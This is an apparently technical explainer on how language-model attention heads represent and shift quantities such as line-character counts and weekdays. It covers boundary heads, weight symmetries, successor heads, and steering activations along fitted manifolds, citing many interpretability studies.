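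One circle gives a broad peak, with the toy score still at 0.88 when 12 characters from the best match. We can add a circle that turns twice over the 150 characters and another that turns three times, then average the three scores. The average score is 0.49 at the same distance. It falls to a minimum of −0.44 at about 31 characters from the peak, then rises to just above zero at about 53. Gurnee and colleagues saw similar ripples in Claude 3.5 Haiku and call them ringing. They argue that ringing results naturally from fitting many distinguishable values into a few dimensions. It does little harm, because the softmax that turns scores into attention weights favours the highest score.

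The extra circles also explain how a matrix can slide a complicated curve along itself. To move every count forward by ε, the matrix rotates the first circle by εδ, the second by 2εδ and the third by 3εδ. Most strongly bent curves have no such matrix. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, Fourier components, which correspond to circles like these, captured at most 10% less of the count curve's variance than the best possible directions, so the real curve is close to one that a matrix can slide.

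### Several heads for one subtraction

A single boundary head can't indicate how many characters remain, because its score decreases on both sides of the peak. The table gives the scores of three toy heads, each with one circle.

| Characters remaining | Head with ε = 5 | Head with ε = 11 | Head with ε = 17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.88 |
| 11 | 0.97 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 17 | 0.88 | 0.97 | 1.00 |

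The middle head gives the same score with 5 characters left as with 17. The other two heads distinguish these cases. Gurnee and colleagues describe this ambiguity in one of the real boundary heads, which produces similar outputs with 5 and 17 characters left.

Several layers of the model have sets of about three boundary heads, and the heads in a set have different offsets. For one set, Gurnee and colleagues trained probes for the number of characters remaining and projected each head's output onto them. One head's output varied most between 0 and 10 and between 15 and 20 characters remaining, another's between 10 and 20, and a third's between 5 and 15.

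Each head's output was almost one-dimensional, but the sum of the three traced a curve of evenly spaced values in two dimensions, which captured 92% of the variance. One head might write along a line because it divides its attention between the newline and other tokens whose contribution hardly changes. Its output is then a mixture of two fixed vectors, and all such mixtures lie on a straight segment. Three heads with different offsets move along their own segments at different times, so their sum can bend.

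The boundary heads compute the subtraction k − i as a group. A single head computes a score that peaks at a particular difference. If f in the equation ψ(f(x)) = T(θ(x)) is one head, no readout ψ can recover the number of characters remaining over the whole range from its output.

The model builds the character count in a similar way. In the first layer, each of several heads attends to the previous newline for a certain number of tokens, then spreads its attention over recent tokens. Its output roughly estimates the count from the number of tokens in the line, at about four characters each, with a correction if the recent tokens are long or short. No single head computes the count. Each writes roughly along a straight line too, and only their sum forms a curve. Five heads in the first layer predicted the count with an R² of 0.93, and eleven heads in the first two layers reached 0.97.

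### Changing the counts inside the model

To check whether the model uses these curves, Gurnee and colleagues zeroed the directions that encode the character count in one early layer. The loss rose sharply when the correct next token was a newline but changed little otherwise. Removing the two dimensions that encode the number of characters remaining had the same effect.

They also changed the character count in the "aluminum" passage by subtracting the average activation for 42 characters and adding the average for another count, at the last two tokens and in three adjacent early layers. Changing only the six dimensions of the count curve was enough to alter whether the model broke the line. Substituting a different number of characters remaining at the last token also controlled the newline prediction.

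The model therefore depends on both quantities. But these interventions act on the residual stream, which contains the combined output of many heads, so they don't test the offset of any one boundary head. To test one head's offset, one could change the width from 50 to 60 in that head's keys alone and check whether its attention peaks ten characters later.

Gurnee and colleagues also disturbed the heads by editing the input text. Some of the heads involved in counting normally attend from one newline to the previous one, but in listings of code changes they also attend to "@@". When "@@" was inserted into the "aluminum" passage, these heads attended to it, and the model no longer predicted the newline, which originally had a probability of 0.79. They tried 180 two-character strings. Most had only a moderate effect, and strings that drew more attention away from the usual tokens tended to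 reduce the newline's probability more. This links the heads to the behaviour, although a stray piece of code may also affect the prediction in other ways.

The effect of removing an entire head would be hard to interpret, because a head can perform unrelated functions. *HeadVis* (Luger, Kamath and colleagues, 2026) examines one of the heads that compute line width in the same model. On ordinary text, this head also attends from "776" to "1" in the year 1776 and from "ability" to "interpret" in "interpretability".

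### Which curve rotates?

The turner, the hypothetical head from the first section, writes a rotated weekday circle to the residual stream, but a boundary head doesn't add a rotated count to it, because the model uses the head's queries and keys only to compute attention scores.

Even inside the head, we can't say whether the query matrix or the key matrix performs the rotation. For a current activation x and an earlier activation y, the score is

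(W_Q x)ᵀ(W_K y) = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y.

Now take any invertible matrix M. Replace W_K with MW_K and W_Q with M⁻ᵀW_Q, where M⁻ᵀ is the transpose of M's inverse. The score becomes

xᵀ W_Qᵀ M⁻¹ M W_K y.

M⁻¹ and M cancel, so every score and the model's output stay the same. Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, include this in their survey of changes to a network's weights that don't affect its output. Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, calculates that this kind of freedom accounts for about 1/(2H) of the parameters in a standard attention layer with H heads, or about 1.6% with 32 heads.

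In the toy head, the queries are ahead by ε characters. If M rotates the whole space back by εδ degrees, count i moves to iδ and width k moves to (k − ε)δ. The query matrix then no longer shifts the counts, and the key matrix shifts the widths back by ε characters. We could also split the shift equally between the two matrices. The model behaves the same in all these cases.

Cosine similarities inside the head can also give the wrong offset. Suppose M multiplies the first coordinate of every key by 3 and divides the second by 3, so that the queries change in the opposite way. A query and a key that both lie at 45 degrees on the original circle still have a score of 1, but their cosine similarity falls from 1 to 0.22. The key with the highest cosine similarity to that query is now the one that was originally at 89 degrees. A researcher who read the offset from the cosines would be wrong by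 about 18 characters, even though the head attends exactly as before.

For this reason, *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* argues that angles between queries and keys are not properties of the function a model computes. The same change of weights doesn't affect the residual stream, so it can't alter the cosine of 0.25 that Gurnee and colleagues measured there, but it could alter the cosine of about 1 inside the boundary head.

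Their result is still evidence of a match. If the query for count i equals the key for width i + ε, the score of count i with width k must equal the score of count k − ε with width i + ε. No choice of M can create that symmetry in a head whose scores lack it. But the offset should be measured from the scores, by finding the width with the highest score for each count, without dividing by the lengths of the vectors. Only differences between scores for the same query matter, because the softmax ignores a constant added to all of them.

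The sign of a cosine also doesn't depend on M, because it is the sign of the score. This matters for a head that Luger and colleagues found in Claude 3.5 Haiku. After subtracting the averages, they compared each country's query with the keys of its own cities and found a mean cosine of −0.47, compared with +0.17 in the residual stream. A different M could change the size of this mean, but it could not make a negative cosine between a country and a city positive. Consistent with this, in 98% of 185 test sentences that listed four cities from a country and one foreign city, the head attended from the country's name to the foreign city more than to any of the others.

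### What rotary position encoding changes

Many recent models use rotary position encoding. It groups the numbers in each query and key into pairs, treats each pair as a point in a plane, and turns the point by an angle proportional to the token's position. Different planes turn at different speeds. If R(Δ) is the combined rotation for two tokens that are Δ positions apart, the score is

xᵀ W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K y.

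A change of weights now has to preserve the score at every distance, and most matrices M fail because they don't cancel across R(Δ). *A Geometric Invariant of Attention Predicts Head Specialization from Weights Alone* (Bento, 2026) describes two changes that still work. In each plane, one can rotate the queries and keys by the same angle, and stretch the keys while shrinking the queries by the same factor. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) proves that a head's query and key weights have no other freedom of this kind. For a head with 128 dimensions, the number of free parameters drops from 16,384 to 128, two for each of the 64 planes.

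This doesn't determine which curve rotates. If the toy circle lies in one of the planes, rotating the queries and keys together still moves the offset from one side to the other. Cosines can also still change if the vectors have components in more than one plane. For example, if a query and a key are both (1, 0, 1, 0), their score is 2 and their cosine is 1. Dividing the query's first-plane components by 3 and multiplying the key's by 3 leaves the score at 2 but reduces the cosine to 0.6.

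The matrices W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K are invariant under the permitted changes. Bento also lists other invariants, including the eigenvalues of W_QᵀW_K and the singular values of W_O W_V. These describe a head in general, but supporting a claim about an offset requires evaluating W_Qᵀ R(Δ) W_K on actual counts and widths.

Such a test should account for the token distance Δ. As a line fills up, the current token gets further from the last newline, so R(Δ) changes together with the character count. A head could therefore respond to the end of a line partly through Δ, and comparing counts and widths through W_Q and W_K alone would miss that contribution.

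Bento proposes a number, ρ, for how much a head's scores can depend on distance. It takes the distances 1, 2, 4 and so on up to the length of the context, and averages

‖W_Qᵀ (R(Δ) − I) W_K‖² / ‖W_QᵀW_K‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of a matrix's squared entries. If ρ is zero, the scores don't depend on which of these distances separates the tokens. In four open models, ρ was low for induction heads, which find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what came next. The rank correlation between ρ and a measure of induction ranged from −0.55 to −0.74. A high ρ shows only that a head's weights allow it to respond to distance, not that it does so on a given text.

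### Do other models have these heads?

Outsiders can't inspect the weights of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so it matters whether the result holds in models that anyone can download. Most follow-up studies have looked for the count curve but not the heads.

The broadest of them, T-Tech's *Chasing the Counting Manifold in Open LLMs* (2026), covers models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Llama, Gemma and Qwen families. Accuracy at predicting newlines depended on more than size. It was 19.7% for GPT-2 XL, 63.8% for the much smaller Pythia-410m, and 77.9% for Gemma-2-9B. In Llama-3.1-8B, a linear probe for the character count worked best at layer 5, with an R² of 0.791, compared with 0.363 for the best probe in GPT-2. Three dimensions captured 97.1% of the variance of the average activations in the Llama model.

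T-Tech tested only the representation and did not run interventions or analyze the heads. Its experiments on activations used a single line width of 150 characters, so they could not have revealed a match between counts and different widths. In the Llama, Qwen and Gemma models for which T-Tech fitted a period, the curve turned about once every 155 characters. This is so close to the line width that the measurement would need to be repeated at another width before treating the period as a property of the model.

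In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) intervened on the count curve in Llama-3.1-8B. They found a helix at layer 5, where three dimensions captured 96.8% of the variance of the average activations. Removing those dimensions greatly increased the model's line-breaking errors, while removing three random dimensions had little or no effect.

They then trained the model to bring its activations closer to an ideal helix, without rewarding it for correct line breaks. On lines of up to 300 characters, its average error fell from 13.5 to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on the task reduced it to 4.6. But when they copied only the improved helix into the original model, the error fell only from 13.5 to 12.9. Most of the improvement therefore came from changes outside the helix. The study provides causal evidence about the representation in an open model, but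 it doesn't test which heads read the helix or at what offset.

Chaudhari's *The learning dynamics of geometric structure in transformers* follows a small transformer as it learns to break lines. A curve representing the character count emerged fairly suddenly, around when the model began to predict line breaks accurately. Removing the dimensions that would later hold the count had no effect early in training, but did more and more damage as the curve formed. The attention weights changed in only a few directions during the transition. These results are evidence about the representation and its training, not about an offset between queries and keys. All the lines had the same width, so the model could succeed by learning one threshold for the count, without comparing it with a second curve.

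In *A Shared Subcircuit Lets LLMs Count Down Across Tasks*, Dunefsky, Gurnee and Ameisen (2026) did test the heads on a related task in Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. They asked the model for sentences of a set length, such as a 10-word sentence ending in "telescope". By copying activations between prompts with different target lengths, they found that layer 18 was the last layer where the model used the length stored at the token "-word". Only three heads in that layer wrote much after attending to this token. One was most active early in the sentence, one from the middle onwards and one just before the end, much like a set of boundary heads.

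The same heads also work with lengths that the prompt doesn't state. Dunefsky and colleagues gave the model two random strings of equal length, between 30 and 50 characters, and had it predict where a third should end. The model stored the length at the closing mark of each string. When they replaced the activations there with ones from strings of 10 to 24 characters, the model usually ended the third string at about the new length.

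To compare lengths with positions, they recorded the three heads' actual keys and queries for strings of 5 to 49 characters instead of using probe vectors. After they subtracted the average key and query, each position best matched an equal length in two of the heads. In the third, early positions matched longer lengths. The grids also showed ringing.

The three heads share one key matrix, a common way to save memory. Morrow points out that sharing keys constrains the weights, because any change to the keys has to work for every head that uses them. Since the keys are identical, the third head's different offset must come from its query weights, which answers part of the question about rotation.

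Two features weaken the comparison. First, subtracting the average query can move the peak, because it changes the score of each key by a different amount. Subtracting the average key has no effect on attention, because it changes all the scores for a query by the same amount. Second, Dunefsky and colleagues reported no random head for this comparison, so we don't know how often other heads in the layer would show a similar diagonal.

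## Output-value weights: heads that turn Monday into Tuesday

A shift is easier to find in output-value weights than in query-key weights, because an attention head writes the result into the residual stream, where it can be decoded into tokens from the model's vocabulary. In many language models, researchers have found heads whose weights turn "Monday" into "Tuesday". The weights show that these heads move a token one step along its sequence, but not that they do so by rotating a circle.

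### Restricting the matrix to two planes

A head that attends entirely to one token with activation x writes Wx, where W = W_O W_V. W has millions of entries, but only a small part of it acts on the weekday circle. To isolate that part, a researcher can:

1. find two perpendicular unit vectors that span the plane of the input centroids, and make them the columns of a matrix U_in;
2. do the same for the output plane, which gives U_out;
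3. calculate A = U_outᵀ W U_in.

A is a two-by-two matrix that maps positions in the input plane to positions in the output plane. If the weekdays need five dimensions, U_in has five columns and A is larger.

One option for the output plane is the plane where the unembedding vectors of the seven days mostly lie. The ratio ‖A‖²/‖WU_in‖² is then the share of the head's response that falls in that plane. If the ratio is small, the head writes mostly outside the plane and A captures little of its response.

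The singular value decomposition A = PΣQᵀ splits A into two factors:

A = (PQᵀ)(QΣQᵀ).

The first factor is a rotation or reflection. The second stretches the plane along two perpendicular directions without turning it.

Suppose a model places spring, summer, autumn and winter at 0, 90, 180 and 270 degrees, and a head's matrix A has rows (0, −1) and (2, 0). The table shows what happens when we describe the same head using output axes rotated by 90 degrees.

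| | Original output axes | Turned output axes |
|---|---|---|
| Rows of A | (0, −1) and (2, 0) | (2, 0) and (0, 1) |
| Rotation | 90° | 0° |
| Stretch | 2 and 1 | 2 and 1 |
| Output for spring | (0, 2) | (2, 0) |
| Unembedding vector of "summer" | (0, 1) | (1, 0) |
| Score of "summer" after spring | 2 | 2 |

The rotation depends on the choice of axes, but the stretch and the token scores don't. The token scores stay the same because the unembedding vectors turn with the axes. We should therefore report which token's score each input raises most, and not only the angle of A. The weight changes that made angles ambiguous inside the boundary heads don't matter here, because the equivalent changes to W_O and W_V cancel in their product.

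Eigenvalues can mislead for a similar reason. *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers* uses eigenvalues to describe one head as copying without rotation and another as partly rotational. Eigenvalues depend on comparing a matrix's output with its input along the same axes. This comparison makes sense for a matrix that maps tokens to tokens, but not necessarily for W alone. The carrier copies weekdays into a new plane, yet its matrix can have all-zero eigenvalues.

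A restricted matrix may also act as a projection, which keeps some directions and discards others, instead of a rotation. *Multiplication Beyond Groups* compares one head's output-value matrix with parts of the embedding space and concludes that the head acts as a projection.

### Successor heads

Gould, Ong and colleagues (2023), in *Successor Heads*, used the vocabulary to label both ends of the computation. They calculated

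W_U W_O W_V MLP₀(W_E),

which is the path from token to score described earlier, with the first MLP layer added after the embedding.

The test uses eight sequences: the numbers 1 to 200, number words up to "twenty", "first" to "tenth", days, months, abbreviated days, abbreviated months and letters. A head is correct on "Monday" if "Tuesday" gets a higher score than any other day. The head's successor score is the fraction of tokens across all eight sequences on which it is correct, and a successor head is one that scores above one half.

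Gould and colleagues found successor heads in Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama-2 models with 31 million to 12 billion parameters, but none in GPT-2 Large. They most closely examined head L12H0 in Pythia-1.4B, whose score was eight times that of the model's next-best head.

This is good evidence that the head increments tokens rather than just copying them, because the researchers did not choose the output labels. The first MLP layer probably doesn't do the incrementing, since other heads that received its output should then have scored well too. Gould and colleagues also decoded that layer's output directly, using a tool that translates intermediate activations into predictions. The decoded output gave the successor less than 1% of the time and tended to complete common phrases, such as "morning" after "Sunday".

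The overall score reflects numbers more than weekdays. Of the 294 tokens in the eight sequences, 200 are numbers, before counting variants such as tokens with a leading space, so a head could qualify without incrementing any day. *Towards Interpretable Sequence Continuation* (2023) describes a head in GPT-2, 9.1, that succeeded on 90.63% of number words but did not turn months into the next month. Given a month, it produced the next rank, so "February" would lead to "third". The head apparently used the month's position but did not preserve the information that it was a month.

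### Ten features for the last digit

To find out what L12H0 reads, Gould and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the first MLP layer's output. A sparse autoencoder is a network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a learned list. For each number, they looked for the feature whose removal most reduced the successor's probability.

Numbers with the same last digit often had the same most important feature. On average, the most common one for a given last digit applied to 58.5% of the numbers ending in that digit. Averaging over 100 training runs gave ten "mod 10" features, f₀ to f₉. Multiplying fᵢ by W_U W_O W_V gave a result that favoured numbers ending in i + 1, or in 0 when i was 9.

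They then trained a linear probe to predict the last digit of a number. Its directions had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 with the features. The probe gave the right remainder after division by 10 for 94 of 102 tokens not written in digits, such as number words, months and Roman numerals. This suggests that different sequences share a code for position.

Editing the features could change the head's output. For example, subtracting f₅ from "fifth" and adding f₇ made L12H0 favour "eighth". Edits that raised the last digit worked in 89% of cases for the numbers 20 to 29 and in 53% of comparable cases for months.

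### Results that did not fit

If position and sequence have separate codes, combining the position of "February" with the sequence of "one" should give "two". Gould and colleagues trained a pair of linear maps to do this, and the combined activations decoded to the intended token for every held-out pair. But after they applied the head, the correct successor ranked first for only 90% of those pairs. For Roman numerals, which they had left out of training, it ranked first for 12.5%. For example, combining the position of "III" with the sequence of "one" produced "fourth" instead of "four". The head's output therefore depends on something in the activation besides the position that the maps extracted.

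L12H0 is also biased against decrementing. Given "fifth", it tends to score later ranks above earlier ones. The mod 10 features show no such bias when passed through the head on their own, so they leave out some of the information the head uses. This matters when an edit lowers the last digit. For the numbers 20 to 29, two-thirds of such edits made the head favour a number ten too high.

A rotation of an evenly spaced circle can't by itself explain this bias. If outputs and unembedding vectors lie on matching circles, the values one step before and one step after the right answer get the same score.

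Weekdays fit the ten features worst. Three of the probe's eight errors were Friday, Saturday and Sunday, and the features could not steer the head's output for days or letters. A period of ten also doesn't match the seven-day week. Each step on a ten-step circle is 36 degrees, so seven steps from Monday cover 252 degrees and don't return to it.

| Input | Position modulo 10 | Adding one gives | Position of the correct successor modulo 10 |
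|---|---|---|---|
| Saturday | 6 | 7 | 7 |
| Sunday | 7 | 8 | 1 |
| February | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| December | 2 | 3 | 1 |

February and December have the same position modulo 10 but need different successors, so a head that gets both right must use other information. A probe for positions modulo 7 failed on every day of the week. Feucht and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B also relies on base-10 features for weekday questions, though in its MLP layers.

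### A rotation or a lookup table

The results for the ten features don't require a circle. Let gⱼ be an output direction that favours numbers ending in j, and suppose the features are perpendicular unit vectors. Then the matrix

W = g₁f₀ᵀ + g₂f₁ᵀ + … + g₀f₉ᵀ

sends each fᵢ to gᵢ₊₁, because the other nine terms vanish. We could replace g₄ with g₈ in the term for f₃, and the matrix would send 3 to 8 just as easily. It works as a lookup table, with the features as keys.

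*Muon Learns Facts Better* (2026) calls a matrix that stores such pairs a linear associative memory. In *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025) contrast associative memory, whose keys are arbitrary and contain no information about how the items relate, with geometric memory, where the arrangement of the embeddings reflects those relations. For example, neighbouring numbers might lie close together on a circle.

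Finding a plane that rotates by 36 degrees would not rule out a lookup table. Like the layer with one neuron for each day, a table whose output directions are also perpendicular contains several planes, which rotate by 36, 72, 108 and 144 degrees. If the table's entries are equally strong, the 36-degree plane accounts for only two of its ten dimensions, whereas a head that rotates a single circle acts entirely within that plane.

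The sparse autoencoder can't settle the question either. It is trained to represent each activation with few features, so it might divide even a smooth circle into ten separate directions.

There is some evidence that other models place digits on circles. Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, trained probes to map each digit of a number to a point on a ten-step circle. The probes recovered all the digits of a number 91% of the time in Llama 3 8B and 92% of the time in Mistral 7B. This alone doesn't show that the digits lie on a circle, because a linear map can send any ten linearly independent points to a circle.

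Their intervention is more informative. They reversed a number's activation along a probe's two directions. If the digits lie on a circle, this should change the digit by five. If the digits instead had ten equally strong, perpendicular directions, the original digit would still be stronger than the intended one, 0.6 to 0.4. Llama 3 8B gave exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. The circle therefore seems to carry a substantial part of the information about each digit, but probably not all of it. Levy and Geva did not test a successor head, however.

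Networks can also learn a geometric arrangement when a lookup table would be enough. Noroozizadeh and colleagues trained small networks to memorise which points in a graph were connected. The networks could have stored the connections in a table, which wide ones could find in two training steps. They still went on to arrange the points geometrically, which took about 100 steps.

### Tests that could tell them apart

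If the head rotates a circle, the dot products between the ten input vectors should decrease with distance around the circle, but if it acts as a lookup table, they need not follow any order. Noroozizadeh and colleagues recommend looking at inner products as well as plots, because plots can show that some geometry exists but not how far it extends.

Another test is to remove the 36-degree plane from the input. A head that rotates only the circle in this plane would then lose all information about the digit. A lookup table with ten equally strong entries would still work, because the successor's score would fall only from 1 to 0.8, and the highest-scoring wrong answer would get 0.2. Keeping only this plane wouldn't distinguish the two, because the successor would get the highest score in both cases.

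A researcher could also estimate the plane from eight digits, then check whether the other two lie in it and whether the head turns them by 36 degrees. If the head were a lookup table, there would be no reason to expect either result. In *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) ran a related test on a small transformer that had memorised random facts. They froze its MLP and built new embeddings for different facts. The MLP retrieved these without further training, so it had learned a general way to select information from embeddings and was not storing the facts itself.

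Testing points halfway between two digits doesn't help distinguish the two readings, because W is linear and sends the midpoint of two inputs to the midpoint of their outputs under either one.

Real heads may fall between a rotation in one plane and a lookup table. Llama-3.1-8B, for instance, represents numbers at several periods. Each additional period adds another plane, and a code that uses every possible period equally is the same as a lookup table.

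### When singular vectors match features

Singular value decomposition of the full matrix W can find candidate features without first fitting a plane to the data. In *Beyond Components*, Ahmad, Joshi and Modi (2025) decomposed output-value matrices this way, then searched for the fewest singular directions needed to preserve a model's predictions. They concluded that a single head can perform several separate functions along different directions.

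But singular vectors don't have to match the features a model uses. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied when they do in query-key matrices, in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They proved that if a head only has to respond to one pair of features, training produces a matrix with one non-zero singular value. The singular vectors for that value are the two features, adjusted for correlations with other features. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, the singular vectors match them exactly. In a toy model with features about as unevenly spread as those in GPT-2, the average cosine similarity was above 0.75.

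The evidence from real models is indirect. In Pythia-160M, one to four singular vectors were typically enough to account for a head's attention to a token, and randomly rotating the singular vectors destroyed this pattern. Franco and colleagues did not compare singular vectors with known features in a language model. Their theorem is about attention scores, and although similar reasoning may apply to output-value matrices, they did not prove it.

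The singular value decomposition is also ambiguous for circles. A rotation stretches both directions in its plane equally, so the two singular values are the same, and any two perpendicular directions in the plane can serve as singular vectors. The decomposition could therefore find the weekday plane but not the direction of Monday within it. Franco and colleagues avoided such ties in their experiment with twenty feature pairs by giving each pair a different strength.

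### What the weights leave out

A model normalises the residual stream before a head reads it. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) explains that this step can be folded into the weights, except for a scale factor that varies with the input. The scale factor changes the length of Wx but not its direction, so it doesn't affect which day the head favours. It does affect how large the head's output is relative to the outputs of other components.

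Analyzing the weights alone can also produce results for inputs that never occur. L12H0 never receives f₃ by itself, or the first MLP layer's output without everything later layers have added. Using centroids recorded at the head's actual input reduces this problem. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026) similarly takes the data into account when comparing the subspaces that output-value matrices read from and write to. In the small language model it studies, the functional parts of attention layers typically spanned several heads, so one head's matrix may describe only part of a computation.

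A head can also have several functions. Gould and colleagues measured how L12H0 helped Pythia-1.4B predict 128 passages of ordinary text. Incrementing accounted for 38.2% of the head's total reduction in loss. In other cases the head completed acronyms, copied earlier tokens or favoured a later value that was not the immediate successor.

W doesn't determine where the head attends or whether the model needs it. In 64 prompts that required the next number in a list, L12H0 contributed more directly to the right answer than any other head. But *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) found large differences between models on sequences of days, months and numbers. In each model, Xu chose five heads that attended strongly to the current item, replaced their outputs with averages, and compared the effect with that of doing the same to random heads from the same layers.

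| Model | Change in accuracy, chosen heads | Average change, random heads |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | −38 points | −21 points |
| OLMo 1B | −81 points | −57.5 points |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | −2 points | −21 points |

In OLMoE, heads that attend to the previous token mattered far more, and replacing their outputs lowered accuracy by 58 points. Xu chose heads by their attention rather than their output-value weights, so these results don't contradict Gould and colleagues. But the results show why a head that looks suited to incrementing still has to be tested inside the running model.

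## Moving activations along a fitted curve

If a component transforms a coordinate, moving its input along the manifold should move its output as the map predicts. Researchers can test this by editing the input while the network runs. Studies of the weekday circle show that moving an activation from one day to another changes a model's answer, but they disagree about whether the points between the days mean anything.

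### Changing one coordinate

Let σ(θ) be the point on the fitted curve with coordinate θ. To test whether a component f carries out the map T, a researcher can:

1. run the model on a prompt and record the component's input x, which has the coordinate θ;
2. move the input along the curve by α, which gives x′ = x + σ(θ + α) − σ(θ);
3. feed x′ to this component alone, with any attention weights held fixed, and record f(x′);
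4. check whether the coordinate of f(x′) is T(θ + α);
5. put f(x′) in place of f(x), run the rest of the network, and check whether the answer changes accordingly.

On undisturbed prompts, everything that depends on the day changes together, so a fitted map can't distinguish a head that shifts the day from one that copies an answer an earlier layer stored in a second plane. Step 2 distinguishes them by moving the activation only within the first plane. The copying head then still writes the old answer. The curve must stay within the plane under test, because the stored answer also varies with the day and a curve through the full centroids would move it too.

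Step 3 ensures that any change in the output comes from this component, not from others that read the same stream. Step 4 measures the coordinate map, and step 5 tests whether the model's behaviour depends on it.

The main weekday studies used a coarser version of this test. They changed the residual stream, where the change could affect every later component, and then examined a late layer or the model's predictions. Their results describe what the rest of the network does with a position on the circle, so they can't be attributed to a single head or MLP layer.

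### Swapping one day for another

Engels and colleagues found their circles without searching specifically for weekdays. They grouped features that pointed in similar directions, using sparse autoencoders trained on GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, and rebuilt the activations from one group at a time. Among 1,000 groups in GPT-2, they found circles for days, months and the years of the 20th century. When they ranked the groups by how hard it was to split each group's points into simpler features, the weekdays came 9th, the years 15th and the months 28th.

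They intervened on Mistral 7B, which correctly answered 31 of the 49 weekday questions and 125 of 144 similar questions about months, and Llama 3 8B, which correctly answered 29 and 143. They changed the starting day in each weekday question to each of the other six, for a total of 294 interventions. Doing the same with months added 1,584. For each intervention, they replaced the activation at the day's token with the average over all prompts, then adjusted this average until their circular probe's output matched the new day.

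In the early layers, this changed the scores of the old and new answers almost as much as replacing the entire activation with one from a prompt about the new day. It usually worked better than replacing only the five directions of greatest variation, but the circle had an advantage in that comparison. Averaging removed traces of the old day from the rest of the activation, while the five-direction replacement left them there. The circle is therefore enough to set the starting day, but the model may normally use other information too.

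A probe trained on 49 prompts might find a plane that works only for those prompts, so Engels and colleagues repeated the test in Mistral 7B with the plane they had found through the sparse autoencoder. At layer 8, the new answer's score exceeded the old one's by 2.01 on average, compared with 2.58 for the ordinary probe. When they applied both layer-8 probes at layer 6, the new answer still led by 2.32 with the autoencoder's plane, while the ordinary probe had almost no effect.

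They also moved the activation to points that no prompt had produced, at 100 angles and at radii from 0 to twice the circle's radius. The model's top answer depended mainly on the angle. Recording only the top answer can't show whether the model moves gradually from one day to the next, because the top answer always changes abruptly.

These results support the view that the network as a whole applies a shift. For a fixed duration, moving the starting day forward by one day tends to move the answer forward by one day. The results don't show which components do the addition.

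### Steering smoothly between days

In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026) studied the path between days in activation space. They asked Llama-3.1-8B questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded activations at layer 28 of 32, at the last token before the answer. They grouped these activations by the correct answer and fitted a smooth closed curve through the seven centroids. A position on the curve therefore represents the day the model is about to name, not the day in the question.

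They compared moving along this curve with moving in a straight line between two days. On an evenly spaced circle of radius 1, the midpoint of the line from Monday to Thursday is only 0.22 from the centre. Here, each day's score is the dot product of the activation with that day's position. At the midpoint of the line, Tuesday and Wednesday each score 0.20, while Monday and Thursday each score 0.05. Halfway along the arc, those scores are 0.90 and 0.22. The straight path therefore weakens the information about the day where the intermediate days should score highest.

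The model behaved much as this example suggests. As Wurgaft and colleagues moved the activation along the curve in 50 steps, probability shifted from each day to the next. Along the straight line, probability tended to jump between days that were not neighbours. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary by the same researchers, notes that the straight path also produced predictions that were not days.

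To measure this, they fitted a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and added up how far the steered outputs strayed from it. The total was 0.34 along the activation curve and 0.93 along the straight line for weekdays, and 0.36 and 1.09 for months. However, steering along the curve changed only 64 dimensions and kept the rest of each prompt's activation, while straight-line steering replaced the whole activation with a mixture of averages. Some of the gap in totals may therefore come from the discarded context and not from the shape of the path.

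They also searched for activations that would make the output probabilities follow the second curve. The search started from a straight line, but the path it found was closer to the activation curve, with an R² of 0.77 compared with 0.42 for a straight line. This is good evidence that the ring's shape affects the model's output at this layer.

It is weaker evidence that the points between days are meaningful. A network computes a continuous function, so its output must pass through intermediate values as the activation moves from Monday to Tuesday. Wurgaft and colleagues also averaged the outputs over 16 prompts. If the output for each prompt switched abruptly at a slightly different point, the average would still change gradually.

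### Seven steps around the ring

Gupta and colleagues fitted the same kind of curve but moved activations much earlier in the network. They used sentences such as "On Monday, she missed her train", changed the activation at the weekday token in layer 2, and measured the effect at the end of the sentence. Moving the activation around the ring at a constant speed had little effect near each day and a large effect between days, so a plot of the total change looked like a staircase with seven steps.

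They then measured sensitivity, meaning how much a tiny change at layer 2 changes the layer-28 activation. Sensitivity had seven minima, one at each weekday. These minima extended inwards and outwards from the ring like the spokes of a wheel.

The table shows how many times more sensitive the models were between the days than at the days themselves. A value of 1 means no difference.

| Direction of the small change | Llama-3.1-8B | Mistral 7B | GPT-2 XL |
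|---|---|---|---|
| Along the ring | 3.71 | 6.68 | 1.34 |
| Towards or away from the centre | 1.14 | 1.39 | 0.98 |
| Random direction unrelated to the ring | 1.09 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| All directions combined | 1.12 | 1.30 | 1.01 |

Most of the contrast is along the ring. This is what one would expect if later layers push activations towards the nearest day.

Sensitivity may also indicate which activations a model normally produces. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, found regions where small changes to an activation barely affect the output, separated by boundaries where such changes affect it strongly. *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024) reports that real activations lie in such regions but artificial ones built from sparse-autoencoder features do not. By this standard, the seven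 days look natural and the points between them don't. But Gupta and colleagues caution that nobody yet knows whether low sensitivity reliably identifies natural activations, and the combined difference in Llama is only 12%.

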